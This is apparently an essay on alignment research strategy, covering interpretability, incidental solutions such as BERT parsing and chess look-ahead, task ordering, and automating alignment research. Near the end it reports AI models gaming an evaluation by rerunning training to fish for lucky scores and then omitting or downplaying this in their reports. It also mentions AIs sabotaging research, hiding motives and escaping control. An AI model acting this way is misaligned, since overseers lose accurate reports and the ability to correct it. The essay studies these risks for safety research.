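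However, Vapnik's method and probes both need correctly labeled examples. Researchers can collect plenty of harmful requests, but they have few confirmed examples of a capable model secretly planning against them. A probe trained on staged lies might fail on real ones, much as ARC's reporter might learn to say what people believe rather than what the model knows. So probes can replace full understanding for some tasks, but they may not be able to for detecting the hardest cases of deception.

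By 2026, Anthropic was using evidence from inside its models in safety audits, for example to look for signs that a model's awareness of being tested had affected its choices. Such evidence is useful even without a complete account of the model, but it is far from showing that the model has no hidden motives.

Different approaches to safety need very different things from interpretability:

| Approach | What it needs from inside the model |
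|---|---|
| Certifying that a superintelligent AI has no hidden bad motives | Probably a nearly complete understanding, unless evidence from behaviour can be made strong enough |
| Redirecting an AI's search toward a chosen concept, as Wentworth hopes to do | A way to find that concept and the search process |
| ARC's estimates of rare catastrophes | An explanation that an algorithm can use, even if no person can understand it |
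| Probes | Access to the model's activity, and labelled examples |
| AI control | Nothing, if restrictions and monitoring of behaviour are enough |
| Never building superintelligent agents | Nothing for this purpose |

Interpretability isn't strictly necessary because of the last two approaches, but they may not be reliable. Nanda is pessimistic about any safeguard against superintelligence because it is hard to foresee how a much smarter system would evade it. For the period before AI becomes broadly superhuman, someone who shares Christiano's estimate of how likely existing methods are to fail could put P(X needed) for explanations like ARC's at roughly 0.2 to 0.3.

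## Subproblems solved without anyone working on them

Even if every solution needs X, people may not have to work on it. An employer who arranges the family's move abroad may get the passports as well as the flights and the flat. This possibility lowers one term in the formula for the value of work on X, the chance that X would stay unsolved without that work. How much it lowers that chance depends on what counts as "solved."

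### What an incidental solution provides

Suppose the employer sends an agent who travels with the family and carries their passports. Whether this solves the family's passport problem depends on what the family needs.

| "X is solved" can mean | In the family's case | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The finished system does X | The family gets across every border | Watch what happens at the borders |
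| People can get X out of the system | The agent hands over the passports when the family asks | Ask for them, and see whether they are genuine |
| People understand how the system does X | The family knows how the agent got the passports | See whether they can predict when the agent will fail |

When X comes as a by-product, the finished system does X, but people may be unable to extract X from it or understand how it works. This may not matter to a family that never leaves the agent's side, but it would matter a lot to one that might someday need to get away from the employer.

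### Grammar inside a language model

Engineers used to process text with a pipeline of separate programs. One program labelled each word as a noun, a verb and so on. The next parsed the sentence by grouping its words into phrases. Later programs worked out who did what to whom, and which words referred to the same person or thing. Each program used the output of earlier ones, so parsing looked like a necessary subproblem for any machine that could handle language.

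*BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) looked for these steps inside BERT, an early language model from Google. BERT had learned from 3.3 billion words of English by filling in missing words and judging whether one sentence followed another. Nobody had taught it grammar. The researchers left the model unchanged and trained probes to read grammatical labels from its internal activity. They compared probes given only the first few of its 24 layers with probes given more. On average, the labels became readable in much the same order as in the old pipeline, with parts of speech first, then phrases, and links between words that refer to the same thing last.

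Individual sentences could depart from this order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", probes on the early layers labelled Toronto as a place. In later layers, after a probe had identified Toronto as the thing being "smoked", the label changed to an organisation, in this case a sports team.

People could extract something like a parse from BERT, although no one had tried to put one there. But extracting it depended on older research. Researchers trained the probes on sentences labelled by hand with categories that linguists had worked out long before. Without those categories, the researchers wouldn't have known what to look for.

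Tenney and colleagues warn that finding a pattern in BERT with a probe doesn't show how BERT uses it. BERT might have kept track of grammar without relying on it, in which case parsing wasn't necessary. Either way, nobody needed to build parsers separately as a step toward machines that handle language. Today's leading models write software and prove theorems, and their developers don't give them a parser first.

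### Chess without a game tree

Soares used the history of computer chess to argue that basic concepts have to come first. In MIRI's essay explaining its approach, he recalls that Edgar Allan Poe wrote in 1836 about the Mechanical Turk, a machine that supposedly played chess. The Turk was a hoax, and Poe argued that it had to be, because each step in a calculating machine follows necessarily from the one before, but no move in chess follows necessarily from another.

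In 1950 Claude Shannon explained how a computer could play perfect chess in principle. It would build a game tree, which lists every legal move, every reply to each move, and so on to the end of every possible game. It would then work backwards to see which moves lead to a win. Deep Blue, the program that beat the human world champion, came 46 years after Shannon's paper. Soares concludes that someone who knew only what Poe knew would not have been ready to write a practical chess program.

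In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a network that plays chess very well without building a search tree. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in each position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would have taken a single computer about 24 years. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict these estimates. To play, the network scores each legal move and picks the highest-scoring one.

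It reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It had not simply memorised the answers, since only 1.33% of the puzzles in its test started from a position in its training data. It did less well against other programs:

| Player | Searches a tree while playing? | Lichess rating against bots | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 270-million-parameter network | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
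| Stockfish 16, as used to label the data | Yes | 2713 | 99.8% |
| Leela Chess Zero, move-choosing network only | No | 2224 | 88.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, with search | Yes | 2620 | 99.6% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a general language model | No | 1755 | 66.5% |

This is only a partial counterexample to Soares's argument. The trained network doesn't need a game tree, but Stockfish searched one to produce every label in the training data. The researchers also had to use Stockfish during play, because in some completely won positions the network kept switching between ways of winning and never finished the game. When the network rated each of its top five moves more than 99% likely to win, and Stockfish's evaluations agreed, they used Stockfish to choose among them. Someone with Poe's knowledge could not have built this system, because they would not have had Stockfish.

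The language model played much worse, but it is a better example of an incidental solution because it learned to play from text rather than from 15 billion expert labels.

### A network that looks ahead and then ignores what it finds

A network that builds no explicit search tree may still look ahead internally. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, using the network that chooses moves for Leela, a very strong chess engine, with the engine's search switched off. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that this network could solve and a weaker one could not, because rules of thumb are less likely to solve those. Each puzzle has a single best line, which starts with Leela's move, the opponent's reply and Leela's follow-up.

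Leela stores information separately for each of the board's 64 squares. The researchers replaced the information for one square with what the network had computed for a slightly different position, and measured how much less likely the right move became. Replacing the information for the square where the *follow-up* move would land had an unusually large effect. At one layer, the average effect was equal to cutting the probability of the right first move from 50% to 13%. A probe could also read the follow-up move from the network's activity with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for an untrained copy of the network.

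This is good evidence that Leela looks ahead. Jenner and colleagues didn't work out exactly how it does so, or whether it compares several lines of play.

A year later, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) worked out which move the same network would have chosen if it had stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, a middle layer had the right move and the final layer changed it to a wrong one. Using the earlier team's criteria, the researchers collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved.

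The network's look-ahead was working normally in the forgotten puzzles, but 87.3% of them required a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network played a quiet move instead. When the researchers adjusted its internal activity to weaken its preference for safe play, it found the right move in 71.7% of them. The same training had produced both the look-ahead and the preference, and in these positions the preference overrode the look-ahead.

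An AI can work out the right answer internally without that answer determining what it does, so researchers who find such an answer still have to check whether the AI acts on it.

### When competence guarantees X

In language and chess, researchers had to look inside a network to find out whether it contained X. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any sufficiently capable agent must contain a particular X, a world model. Here, a world model is a list of roughly how likely each result is when the agent takes a given action in a given state.

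They consider a world with a finite number of states, in which the probabilities never change and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent always knows which state it is in. People can give it goals made up of as many as *n* steps. It doesn't have to be perfect, but for every such goal, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. By observing only which actions the agent chooses for different goals, an outsider can then work out each probability P with an error of at most

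√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The method is to offer the agent a choice. Suppose that pressing a worn button lights a lamp 30% of the time, and that a robot can switch the lamp off and press again. Somebody tells the robot to achieve either one of these goals:

- Step left, then press the button 100 times and have the lamp light at most *k* times.
- Step right, then press the button 100 times and have the lamp light more than *k* times.

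A competent robot steps right if *k* is well below 30 and left if *k* is well above 30. The value of *k* at which it switches is therefore a good estimate of how often the button works, obtained without asking the robot any questions about the button.

For a perfect agent and P = 0.3, the formula guarantees an error of at most 6.5 percentage points if the agent can handle goals of 101 steps, and 0.65 points if it can handle 10,001. An agent that often fails must still have an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals. The theorem doesn't cover agents that care only about the result of their next action, and Richens and colleagues proved that nobody could recover the probabilities from such an agent's choices.

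They also tried the method in a simulated world with 20 states and 5 possible actions. Their agent didn't meet the theorem's assumptions, because there were always some goals it failed at completely. The method still recovered a model with a low average error, and the error fell as the agent learned to handle longer goals.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and can't see everything. Oddly, this version can apply even if the agent sees nothing at all, because the goals describe what is really happening. The agent can then achieve a goal without knowing that it has. If the goals described what the agent can observe instead, it wouldn't always need to know how the underlying world works. Cifuentes adds that the result might also fail if the agent had to achieve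 its goals quickly.

If every sufficiently capable agent must contain X, such as a world model, nobody needs to work on producing X. Developers either never build such an agent or build one that already contains X. A proof that X is necessary for capability can therefore weaken the case for working on X, because everyone who wants capable AI is already trying to build something that contains it. This doesn't apply if X is necessary only for safety, because an AI can be very capable without it.

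Richens and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion for AI design. Since a capable agent can't avoid learning a world model, they argue for building one deliberately, which may take less data and make the model easier to inspect. That is a reasonable argument about efficiency. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes world models as a popular direction but calls the meaning of the term "surprisingly ambiguous". People apply it to video generators and learned simulators as well as to models that predict the results of actions. The theorem covers only the last kind, so it doesn't show that a capable agent contains the others.

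The theorem also guarantees less access to the world model than it may seem to. Richens and colleagues note that they proved that the agent's choices encode a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan. To extract the model, people need an agent that sincerely pursues whatever goal they set, which they can't assume if they are worried about its motives. They also need to state each goal in terms of states they can identify, and identifying the right states was the unsolved part of MIRI's diamond example. Finally, they have to repeat the procedure for every action in every state, which is feasible for 20 states but not for a trillion.

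### Do language models know what people value?

The best-known dispute about an incidental solution in alignment is over human values. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky imagines asking a genie to get your mother away from the centre of a burning building, and the genie throws her out of it. You also wanted her alive and unhurt but didn't say so, and a complete list of everything you care about would be very long.

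In 2023, Matthew Barnett, in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that GPT-4 had shown this problem to be easier than MIRI expected. He separates three achievements:

- The AI understands human values.
- People have a function they can consult, which reliably tells them how good an outcome is.
- The AI cares about human values.

Barnett agrees that MIRI's researchers never thought getting an AI to understand human values would be the obstacle, and always expected it to be hard to make an AI care about them. But he thinks they also expected it to be hard to get a usable function for judging outcomes. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI, and said the first difficulty was everything Mickey had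 left out of the objective. GPT-4 usually does what people mean, and gives sensible answers when they ask whether an outcome is good. Barnett didn't think this solved the problem completely, but he expected later models to judge outcomes about as well as an ordinary person.

Barnett claims that people can get human values *out* of the model. This is stronger than Shah's remark to Armstrong that even GPT-3 contained a lot of information about those values.

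As Barnett summarises their position, Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger reply that the hard part was always making an AI care about human values, or any other target people choose, rather than making it know what humans value. Bensinger acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early, before it could match people at science in general. Barnett suspects they had expected this ability to arrive only just before AGI, too late to help with alignment.

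In the discussion of Barnett's essay, Soares added that answering moral questions as well as a person does is not enough. He wrote that the difficult part of specifying values is finding concepts that stay good when something very powerful optimises for them. People can't do this directly either. They would need time, care and indirect methods, such as instructing an AI to work out what they would want after long reflection.

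Barnett asked for a prediction of something that people could do but models could not by, say, 2028. Soares offered one but warned that it was only loosely related to the question. He didn't expect upcoming models, if their training data stopped at 1990, to invent such indirect methods when asked what a superintelligent machine should do.

Both sides are partly right, because they want to use the function differently. People who consult a model about ordinary plans need it to be about as reliable as a sensible friend. GPT-4 came close to that, which is progress on a problem that once looked hard. But if an AI searches for the plan the model rates most highly, it may find bad plans that the model overrates, as in Turner's argument about robust grading. Good answers to ordinary questions are very little evidence that the model would rate such plans correctly.

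The solution was partly deliberate. GPT-4 learned about human values as a by-product of predicting text, but OpenAI then had to train it with human feedback to follow instructions and give helpful answers, which made that knowledge easier to use.

A model that knows what people value might still not act on it, just as Leela found the right move in the forgotten puzzles and then played another. In *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith notes that current AIs have to learn very early in their development what people mean by "helpfulness", "harmlessness" and "honesty". He thinks this early understanding makes these ideas more likely to shape an AI's motives, and contrasts this with natural selection, which had no way to aim human motives directly at genetic fitness. If he is right, solving one subproblem incidentally makes another easier, without solving it.

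### When to expect an incidental solution

These cases suggest some conditions that make it more likely that X will come as a by-product:

- **Competence requires X.** An AI can't pursue long and varied goals without information about what its actions will do.
- **Training penalises failures at X in the cases that matter.** Predicting text exposes mistakes about grammar constantly.
- **Somebody has already put X into the data.** Stockfish supplied the results of search, and people's writing is full of moral judgements.
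- **Nothing else the system learns overrides X.** Leela's preference for safe play sometimes beat its look-ahead.
- **X arrives early enough.** A model that understands human values only once it is too dangerous to consult is not much help.

They also make it possible to judge subproblems that nobody has solved yet.

| What the AI has to do | Would failing at it hurt the AI in training? | Is an incidental solution likely? |
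|---|---|---|
| Predict the physical results of its actions | Yes | Yes |
| Judge familiar moral questions as most people would | Yes | Yes, and it has largely happened |
| Report facts truthfully when people can check | Yes, if they do check | Fairly likely |
| Report facts truthfully when people can't check | Not directly, since ARC's human simulator would score just as well | Only if honesty carries over from the cases people can check |
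| Turn down a real chance to escape human control | No, because developers can't safely include one in training | Only if good behaviour carries over from safe situations |

In the last two cases, training may still produce the right behaviour. The hope that ELK will be easy is a hope of this kind. But developers have much less reason to expect the right behaviour here than to expect a capable AI to understand physics, because an AI could fail in either of those two cases and still look excellent in training.

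A good reply to the whole argument from incidental solutions is that people doing safety work may need X in a form they can check. An AI's good values aren't enough if people have to decide whether to trust it before giving it power and can't tell it apart from an AI that is only pretending to have them. Similarly, several proposals for safe AI rely on a world model to test whether a plan is dangerous. A model hidden in the agent's choices can't be used for this until someone extracts it and confirms that it is accurate.

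This difference can change which problem a researcher should choose. In the earlier invented example, the nearly certain subproblem was worth less than the optional one (0.0019 against 0.0045), mainly because it had only a 20% chance of staying unsolved. Suppose that 20% is the chance that nobody will build a system that *does* X, and the chance that nobody will be able to *check* X is 80%. If a safe system needs X in a form people can check and the other factors stay the same, the value of working on the nearly certain subproblem rises to 0.0076, which makes it the better choice.

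The reply doesn't apply to every X. A company that sells a translation program has little need to inspect how the program handles grammar, because customers will notice bad translations and the company can fix them. Checking matters most when the first visible failure could be impossible to correct. The reply also changes what the researcher should work on. If an AI will learn what people value anyway, teaching it more about their values is probably a poor use of time, but finding out whether it will act on them is still an open problem.

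## Whether a part solved separately will fit, and which part to do first

If ordinary work on AI won't solve X, somebody has to solve it deliberately, usually before anyone knows what the rest of the solution will look like. Their solution may not fit the rest, which is why the formula for the value of work on X includes P(solution fits).

### Planning a road trip in pieces

In 2025 Wentworth told a story about friends planning a drive from San Francisco to Los Angeles without a navigation app. Alice takes on the bottleneck, choosing the main road. This takes a while, and meanwhile the others each try to plan a smaller piece.

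One friend works out how to get from Monterey to San Luis Obispo, which looks like progress because San Luis Obispo is much closer to Los Angeles. The directions become useless when Alice eventually picks Interstate 5, which runs well inland of both towns. A plan for the first hour of the trip would be useless too if it followed the coast.

Another friend sees that the group must come through one of two mountain passes, and prepares for both. Half of this work is wasted too, but the other half fits whichever road Alice picks. Neither pass is necessary by itself, because the group could use the other, but the group must use one of them. This makes "one pass or the other" a disjunctive landmark, like "market or school" on the courier's map.

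Wentworth concludes that if you work on a part that isn't the bottleneck, your solution has to work with any solution to the bottleneck that somebody might find. A part can be necessary even if a particular solution to it doesn't meet this requirement. The friends had to cross the middle of California somehow, but the directions from Monterey, though correct, only helped people who were taking the coast road.

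Alignment researchers can solve a necessary subproblem in a way that doesn't fit the systems developers end up building. Suppose somebody builds a lie detector that reads the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. If developers later switch to models that don't write out their reasoning, the detector is useless, even though they still need to catch lies. A researcher who had also built a version for models that reason silently would be prepared for either case.

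### How many solutions does a part have to fit?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that many fields advance through lots of small, compatible improvements and don't have a single bottleneck. In AI, for example, better chips, cleaner data and more efficient training methods all help, and developers can usually combine them. Three changes that each make training 20% more efficient make it about 73% more efficient together.

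Wentworth can accept Greenblatt's reply, because improvements like these already meet the requirement. Cleaner data is useful for training almost any network, so the people who clean it don't need to know the network's design. The reply shows that the requirement is sometimes easy to meet, but it is less clear whether it is easy to meet in alignment. A safer way to train today's language models might combine well with other improvements to those models and still be worthless if a different kind of system comes next.

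Another reader, Ruby, pointed out that betting on one likely route can be sound. Suppose there is an 80% chance that Alice will choose a road over the first pass, and preparing for either pass takes an hour. An hour spent on the first pass gives the friend an 80% chance of having a useful plan. A second hour, spent on the other pass, adds only 20 percentage points, so the friend might do better to use that hour to check the car's brakes.

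A group can also take risks that would look reckless for one person. If ten researchers each prepare for a different approach and exactly one approach turns out to be right, nine will have wasted their time, but the group will have what it needs. If all ten had insisted on a result that fitted every approach, they might have found nothing. One of Wentworth's readers compared insisting on such a result to playing a game using only moves that work against any opponent. The same reader admitted to sometimes undervaluing narrow solutions because it is unpleasant to be the person whose work turns out to be irrelevant.

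This reader thought a partial solution was worth someone's time if it had at least a 1% chance of becoming part of the final solution, or at least a 20% chance of being useful in later work. The reader preferred the second test because it is easier to predict whether a result will help with nearby problems than whether it will end up in a final solution, but acknowledged that researchers sometimes produce results that are useful only to each other.

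A general solution can be hard to use. Logical induction isn't tied to any particular AI design, but it was too impractical for anyone to build into an AI.

### Two necessary steps that undo each other

In the road-trip story, a piece is wasted because the group never needed it. In the Sussman anomaly, a problem in automated planning named after the computer scientist Gerald Sussman, both pieces are needed, but whichever one is done first has to be undone to do the other.

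Blocks A and B are on a table, and block C is on top of A. A robot can move one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of that block. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C, and any successful plan must achieve both of these subgoals.

| What the robot does first | Moves | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Gets A onto B | C to the table, A onto B, **A back to the table**, B onto C, A onto B | 5 |
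| Gets B onto C | B onto C, **B back to the table**, C to the table, B onto C, A onto B | 5 |
| Considers both subgoals together | C to the table, B onto C, A onto B | 3 |

The moves in bold undo a subgoal that the robot had already achieved. If it puts A on B straight away, B is trapped under A and can't go onto C. If it puts B on C straight away, A is at the bottom of the pile. The best plan is to clear C off A, put B on C, and then put A on B. A robot working only on getting A onto B would also clear C off, but would then have no reason to move B first.

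Hoffmann and colleagues deal with this by looking for both the landmarks and their order. Here, B should be on C before A is on B. A planning program can work out this order because it is given the effects of every move.

Amodei's proposed scan for AI models could cause a similar problem. Developers want both a scan that reveals hidden motives and a model that has none. If they build the scan first and then train the model on its results, they may make the scan unreliable and have to rebuild it. Two teams could each do their part well and discover the problem only when they put the parts together.

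### Should researchers start with the hardest part?

In *Focus on the hardest part first*, Johannes Mayer warns that work on the easier parts of an agenda is wasted if the hard part proves impossible.

A commenter disagreed. When A and B look manageable and C is a "scary convoluted mess", the commenter would first ask three things:

- Is there any reason to think the whole problem can be solved, even in principle?
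- Could people get most of the value without solving the hardest part?
- Is it cheap to check whether the obvious approaches to A and B will work?

Starting with C makes sense if the answers are yes, no and no, but the commenter thinks this combination almost never occurs.

The commenter's example is an app that matches parents with daycare centres. The company has to balance its marketing between the two groups, check that the centres are licensed, and make sure everyone can always see an up-to-date calendar of free places. The calendar is the hardest part, and it is impossible to guarantee because a phone that loses its connection must show either old information or none. A company that insisted on solving this first would never open. In practice, connections rarely fail for long, and a slightly outdated calendar is good enough.

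Mayer replied that a company can make money without completely solving any of these problems, but that a partial solution to alignment is no use, because someone who solves 90% of it and then deploys the AI still dies. The commenter considered it an open question whether alignment must be solved completely. That question matters most here, because starting with the hardest part is good advice only if that part is necessary.

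They also disagreed about what belongs on the list. The commenter's C for alignment was the general problem of getting one agent to act faithfully on behalf of another. Mayer objected that this is basically alignment itself. He wants every part of the list to be necessary, and would keep splitting the hard parts until he could see how to solve each piece. By that standard, Soares's sharp left turn is too large to include.

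### A rule for the order

There is an exact answer for a simple case. Suppose that a project needs several independent parts, that a researcher works on one at a time, and that the project ends as soon as one part fails. To minimise the expected cost, the researcher should calculate

cost of the part / (1 − probability that it succeeds)

for each part and start with the lowest number. L. G. Mitten published this result in 1960, as the solution to a problem about the cheapest order in which to carry out a series of tests.

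Suppose part A takes 2 months and has a 90% chance of success, while part C takes 6 months and has a 30% chance. A researcher who starts with A has a 90% chance of going on to C, so the expected time is 2 + 0.9 × 6 = 7.4 months. Starting with C takes an expected 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.6 months. If C took 20 months instead, starting with A would take slightly less time on average, at 20 months compared with 20.6.

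| Cost of C | Number for A | Number for C | Expected cost, A first | Expected cost, C first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 20 | 8.6 | 7.4 | **6.6** |
| 20 months | 20 | 28.6 | **20** | 20.6 |

C is just as likely to fail in the second case, but it takes so much longer that it is worth solving A first. "Hardest first" is therefore ambiguous, because people call a part hard if it will probably fail, which is a reason to do it early, but also if it takes a long time, which is a reason to do it late.

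The rule is easy to prove for two parts. Let c be the effort a part takes and p its probability of success. Doing A first takes c(A) + p(A) × c(C) on average, and doing C first takes c(C) + p(C) × c(A). Rearranging shows that A should go first exactly when c(A)/(1 − p(A)) is smaller than c(C)/(1 − p(C)). With more than two parts, the researcher can compare neighbours in the list and swap any that are in the wrong order.

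*Research as a stochastic decision process* (Steinhardt, 2018) applies the same reasoning to research and recommends doing whatever is most informative per unit of time. When Steinhardt did the easy parts first, he made little progress for over a year. After changing his method, he finished a project about every four months, though he had also changed other things.

He also considers failures that can show up partway through. If a part is equally likely to fail in each remaining week, a researcher who starts on a doomed part will often find out before spending the full time on it. Starting with C is then slightly better even if C would take 20 months, at about 12.2 months against 12.4. Such small differences matter less than his next piece of advice, which is to look for a quick test of each part before doing any of them properly.

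Suppose a one-month trial would reveal half of the cases in which C will fail. Running the trial first, then A, then C, cuts the expected time from 20 months to 14. Choosing the right order without a trial saved only 0.6 months.

For systems with several components, Steinhardt suggests building a prototype in which one component is faked, for example by letting it look up answers it wouldn't have in real use. If the system fails even with a perfect version of that component, there is no point in building the real one. Researchers could use the same approach to test whether a lie detector developed separately would fit into a proposed safety method. In an experiment where they planted the lies themselves, they could give the method a flawless detector and see whether the method works.

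The order doesn't change the 27% chance that both A and C succeed. The rule saves effort, but alignment researchers may be shorter of time than effort. In the example with the 6-month part, two people working on A and C in parallel would finish in 6 months instead of 8. They would do an expected 7.6 months of work between them, one more than a single person using the best order, which may be worthwhile if AI is advancing quickly.

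The rule also assumes that the project ends when a part fails. Even if it does, work on A may be useful to people with other plans, as the commenter expected. This is more likely if A is a robust bottleneck than if only one particular agenda needs it.

### Leaving X to AI systems

A researcher who leaves X until last may never have to do it, because AI systems might be able to do it by then. Carlsmith examines this possibility for alignment research as a whole. He focuses on reaching what Jan Leike called an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), meaning AI that can safely do all the thinking in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts.

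Part of Carlsmith's case for aiming at this milestone is that building such an AI is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. If people could build an aligned superintelligence on their own, they could also build this AI, and then they would have its help with the rest. They might also be able to build this AI but not an aligned superintelligence. Carlsmith recommends the milestone because it looks easier than the full problem and would be extremely helpful. He doesn't claim that every solution has to pass through it, and mentions other routes, such as enhancing human researchers.

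Using AIs to do alignment research could go wrong in several ways. The AIs might secretly pursue their own goals and sabotage the research or hold back their best work. There are few examples of excellent alignment research to train them on. Developers might not put in the tedious effort of making them good at it, or might leave too little time to use them. Carlsmith gives most attention to the possibility that people may be unable to tell whether the research is any good, which would be a problem even if the AIs weren't working against anyone.

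He sorts research by how people can evaluate it. Some research has a number to improve, such as how often a model cheats on its tasks. In ordinary empirical science, people have to interpret results and choose experiments, but they can test an interpretation by checking its other predictions. He thinks much alignment research is like this, and that it should be about as easy to automate as biology or physics. In what he calls conceptual research, neither experiments nor proofs can settle disputes, so people think and argue, and often go on disagreeing, as they do in philosophy. Examples include judging a plan that nobody can test yet and deciding whether the whole case for a system's safety is sound.

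Carlsmith suggests automating the empirical work first and using it to get better at evaluating the conceptual work. AI researchers could run huge numbers of experiments on ways of helping people judge arguments, for instance by splitting a judgement into smaller ones. He admits this may not help much, since a large team of untrained people probably couldn't judge a new paper in string theory, however well somebody divided the task.

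The plan depends on people building the first safe AI researchers without big conceptual advances, or making those advances themselves. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that they can. If people needed a lot of AI help with those advances, they couldn't get it from AI researchers that didn't exist yet. MIRI's filter for problems that people can't safely delegate was meant to identify cases like this.

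### Research that only looks good

Wentworth objected that ordinary science depends on conceptual work too. He had looked up how quickly nerve cells reabsorb certain chemical messengers and found two figures, about 1 millisecond and about 10. Someone who trusted only experiments would repeat both measurements, get the same two numbers, and conclude that biology is messy. Wentworth thought one of the measurements relied on a false assumption, which the researchers might never have noticed making, so it wasn't measuring what they believed.

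Carlsmith agreed that thinking of this explanation takes conceptual skill, but said people could probably test it once an AI had suggested it. Wentworth replied that this only covers the mistakes an AI points out. If you ask an AI whether a paper is missing any important idea, you can usually check an idea it names, but if it says the paper looks good, you can't check that nothing is missing. Wentworth had already seen language models praise a theory of his without mentioning that it was confused.

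Carlsmith answered that AI companies face the same difficulty when they want good ideas for making AI more capable, so they have a strong incentive to solve it. That is a fair reply for research whose failures eventually become obvious. Another reader objected that developers can measure progress in capabilities by something as crude as revenue, and can try again after a failure. In alignment, people may have only their own faulty judgement to rely on and may not get a second attempt. Carlsmith accepted that capabilities research might be inherently easier to automate than alignment research.

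### What AI researchers could do in 2026

Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI is speeding up research a great deal, mainly where success is easy to measure. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that most of the acceleration was probably due to AI.

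The estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Still, the result surprised some well-informed people. Mowshowitz (2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*) reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

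Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that for the overall pace of AI progress to have doubled, researchers must be working much more than twice as fast. Progress also comes from more computing power for training, so algorithms would have to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, and researchers would have to do 4 to 9 times as much work. Cotra raises this to very roughly 10 times because new ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12 times.

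AI did much worse when it had to come up with the ideas. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 GPU hours each to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published and the models had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, adjusted for how much it slowed training, and seems to have been copied from older methods. Claude Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

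Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs until one scored well by chance. Claude Fable 5 wrote in its notes that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and mentioned them only in passing in its report. GPT-5.6 Sol left them out of its report. This is the sort of work that Wentworth worries about. The researchers caught it because they could recalculate the score and compare it with a human result. Neither check is possible for a plan that nobody can test yet. Newer models did better, but they had probably seen the human method in training, and they still didn't match it.

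In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on questions that have no single score to improve. They gave the agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars of computing, then asked the papers' original authors to review the results. The agents did all of the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers. Kirgis and colleagues found five recurring weaknesses, including poor judgement about what is good enough to publish. Two papers is a very small sample, and the reviewers may have favoured their own approach. But agents that can't tell when a result is good enough would be particularly bad at the conceptual parts of alignment.

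Chen and colleagues' agents had benchmarks to guide them, so P(not solved otherwise) should fall mainly for subproblems with good benchmarks. These abilities are changing quickly, so a test from July or October may already understate what the best models can do.

Waiting for better AI also uses up time. If Anthropic really is advancing twice as fast, people may need the solution to a subproblem in two years instead of the four they expected. AI can speed up work on the subproblem too, but perhaps by less than it speeds up the researchers. If labour and experiments matter equally, as Cotra assumes, ten times as much labour produces only about three times as much progress. Conceptual work needs few experiments, so it could benefit more from extra labour, but people would also find bad work hardest to notice there.
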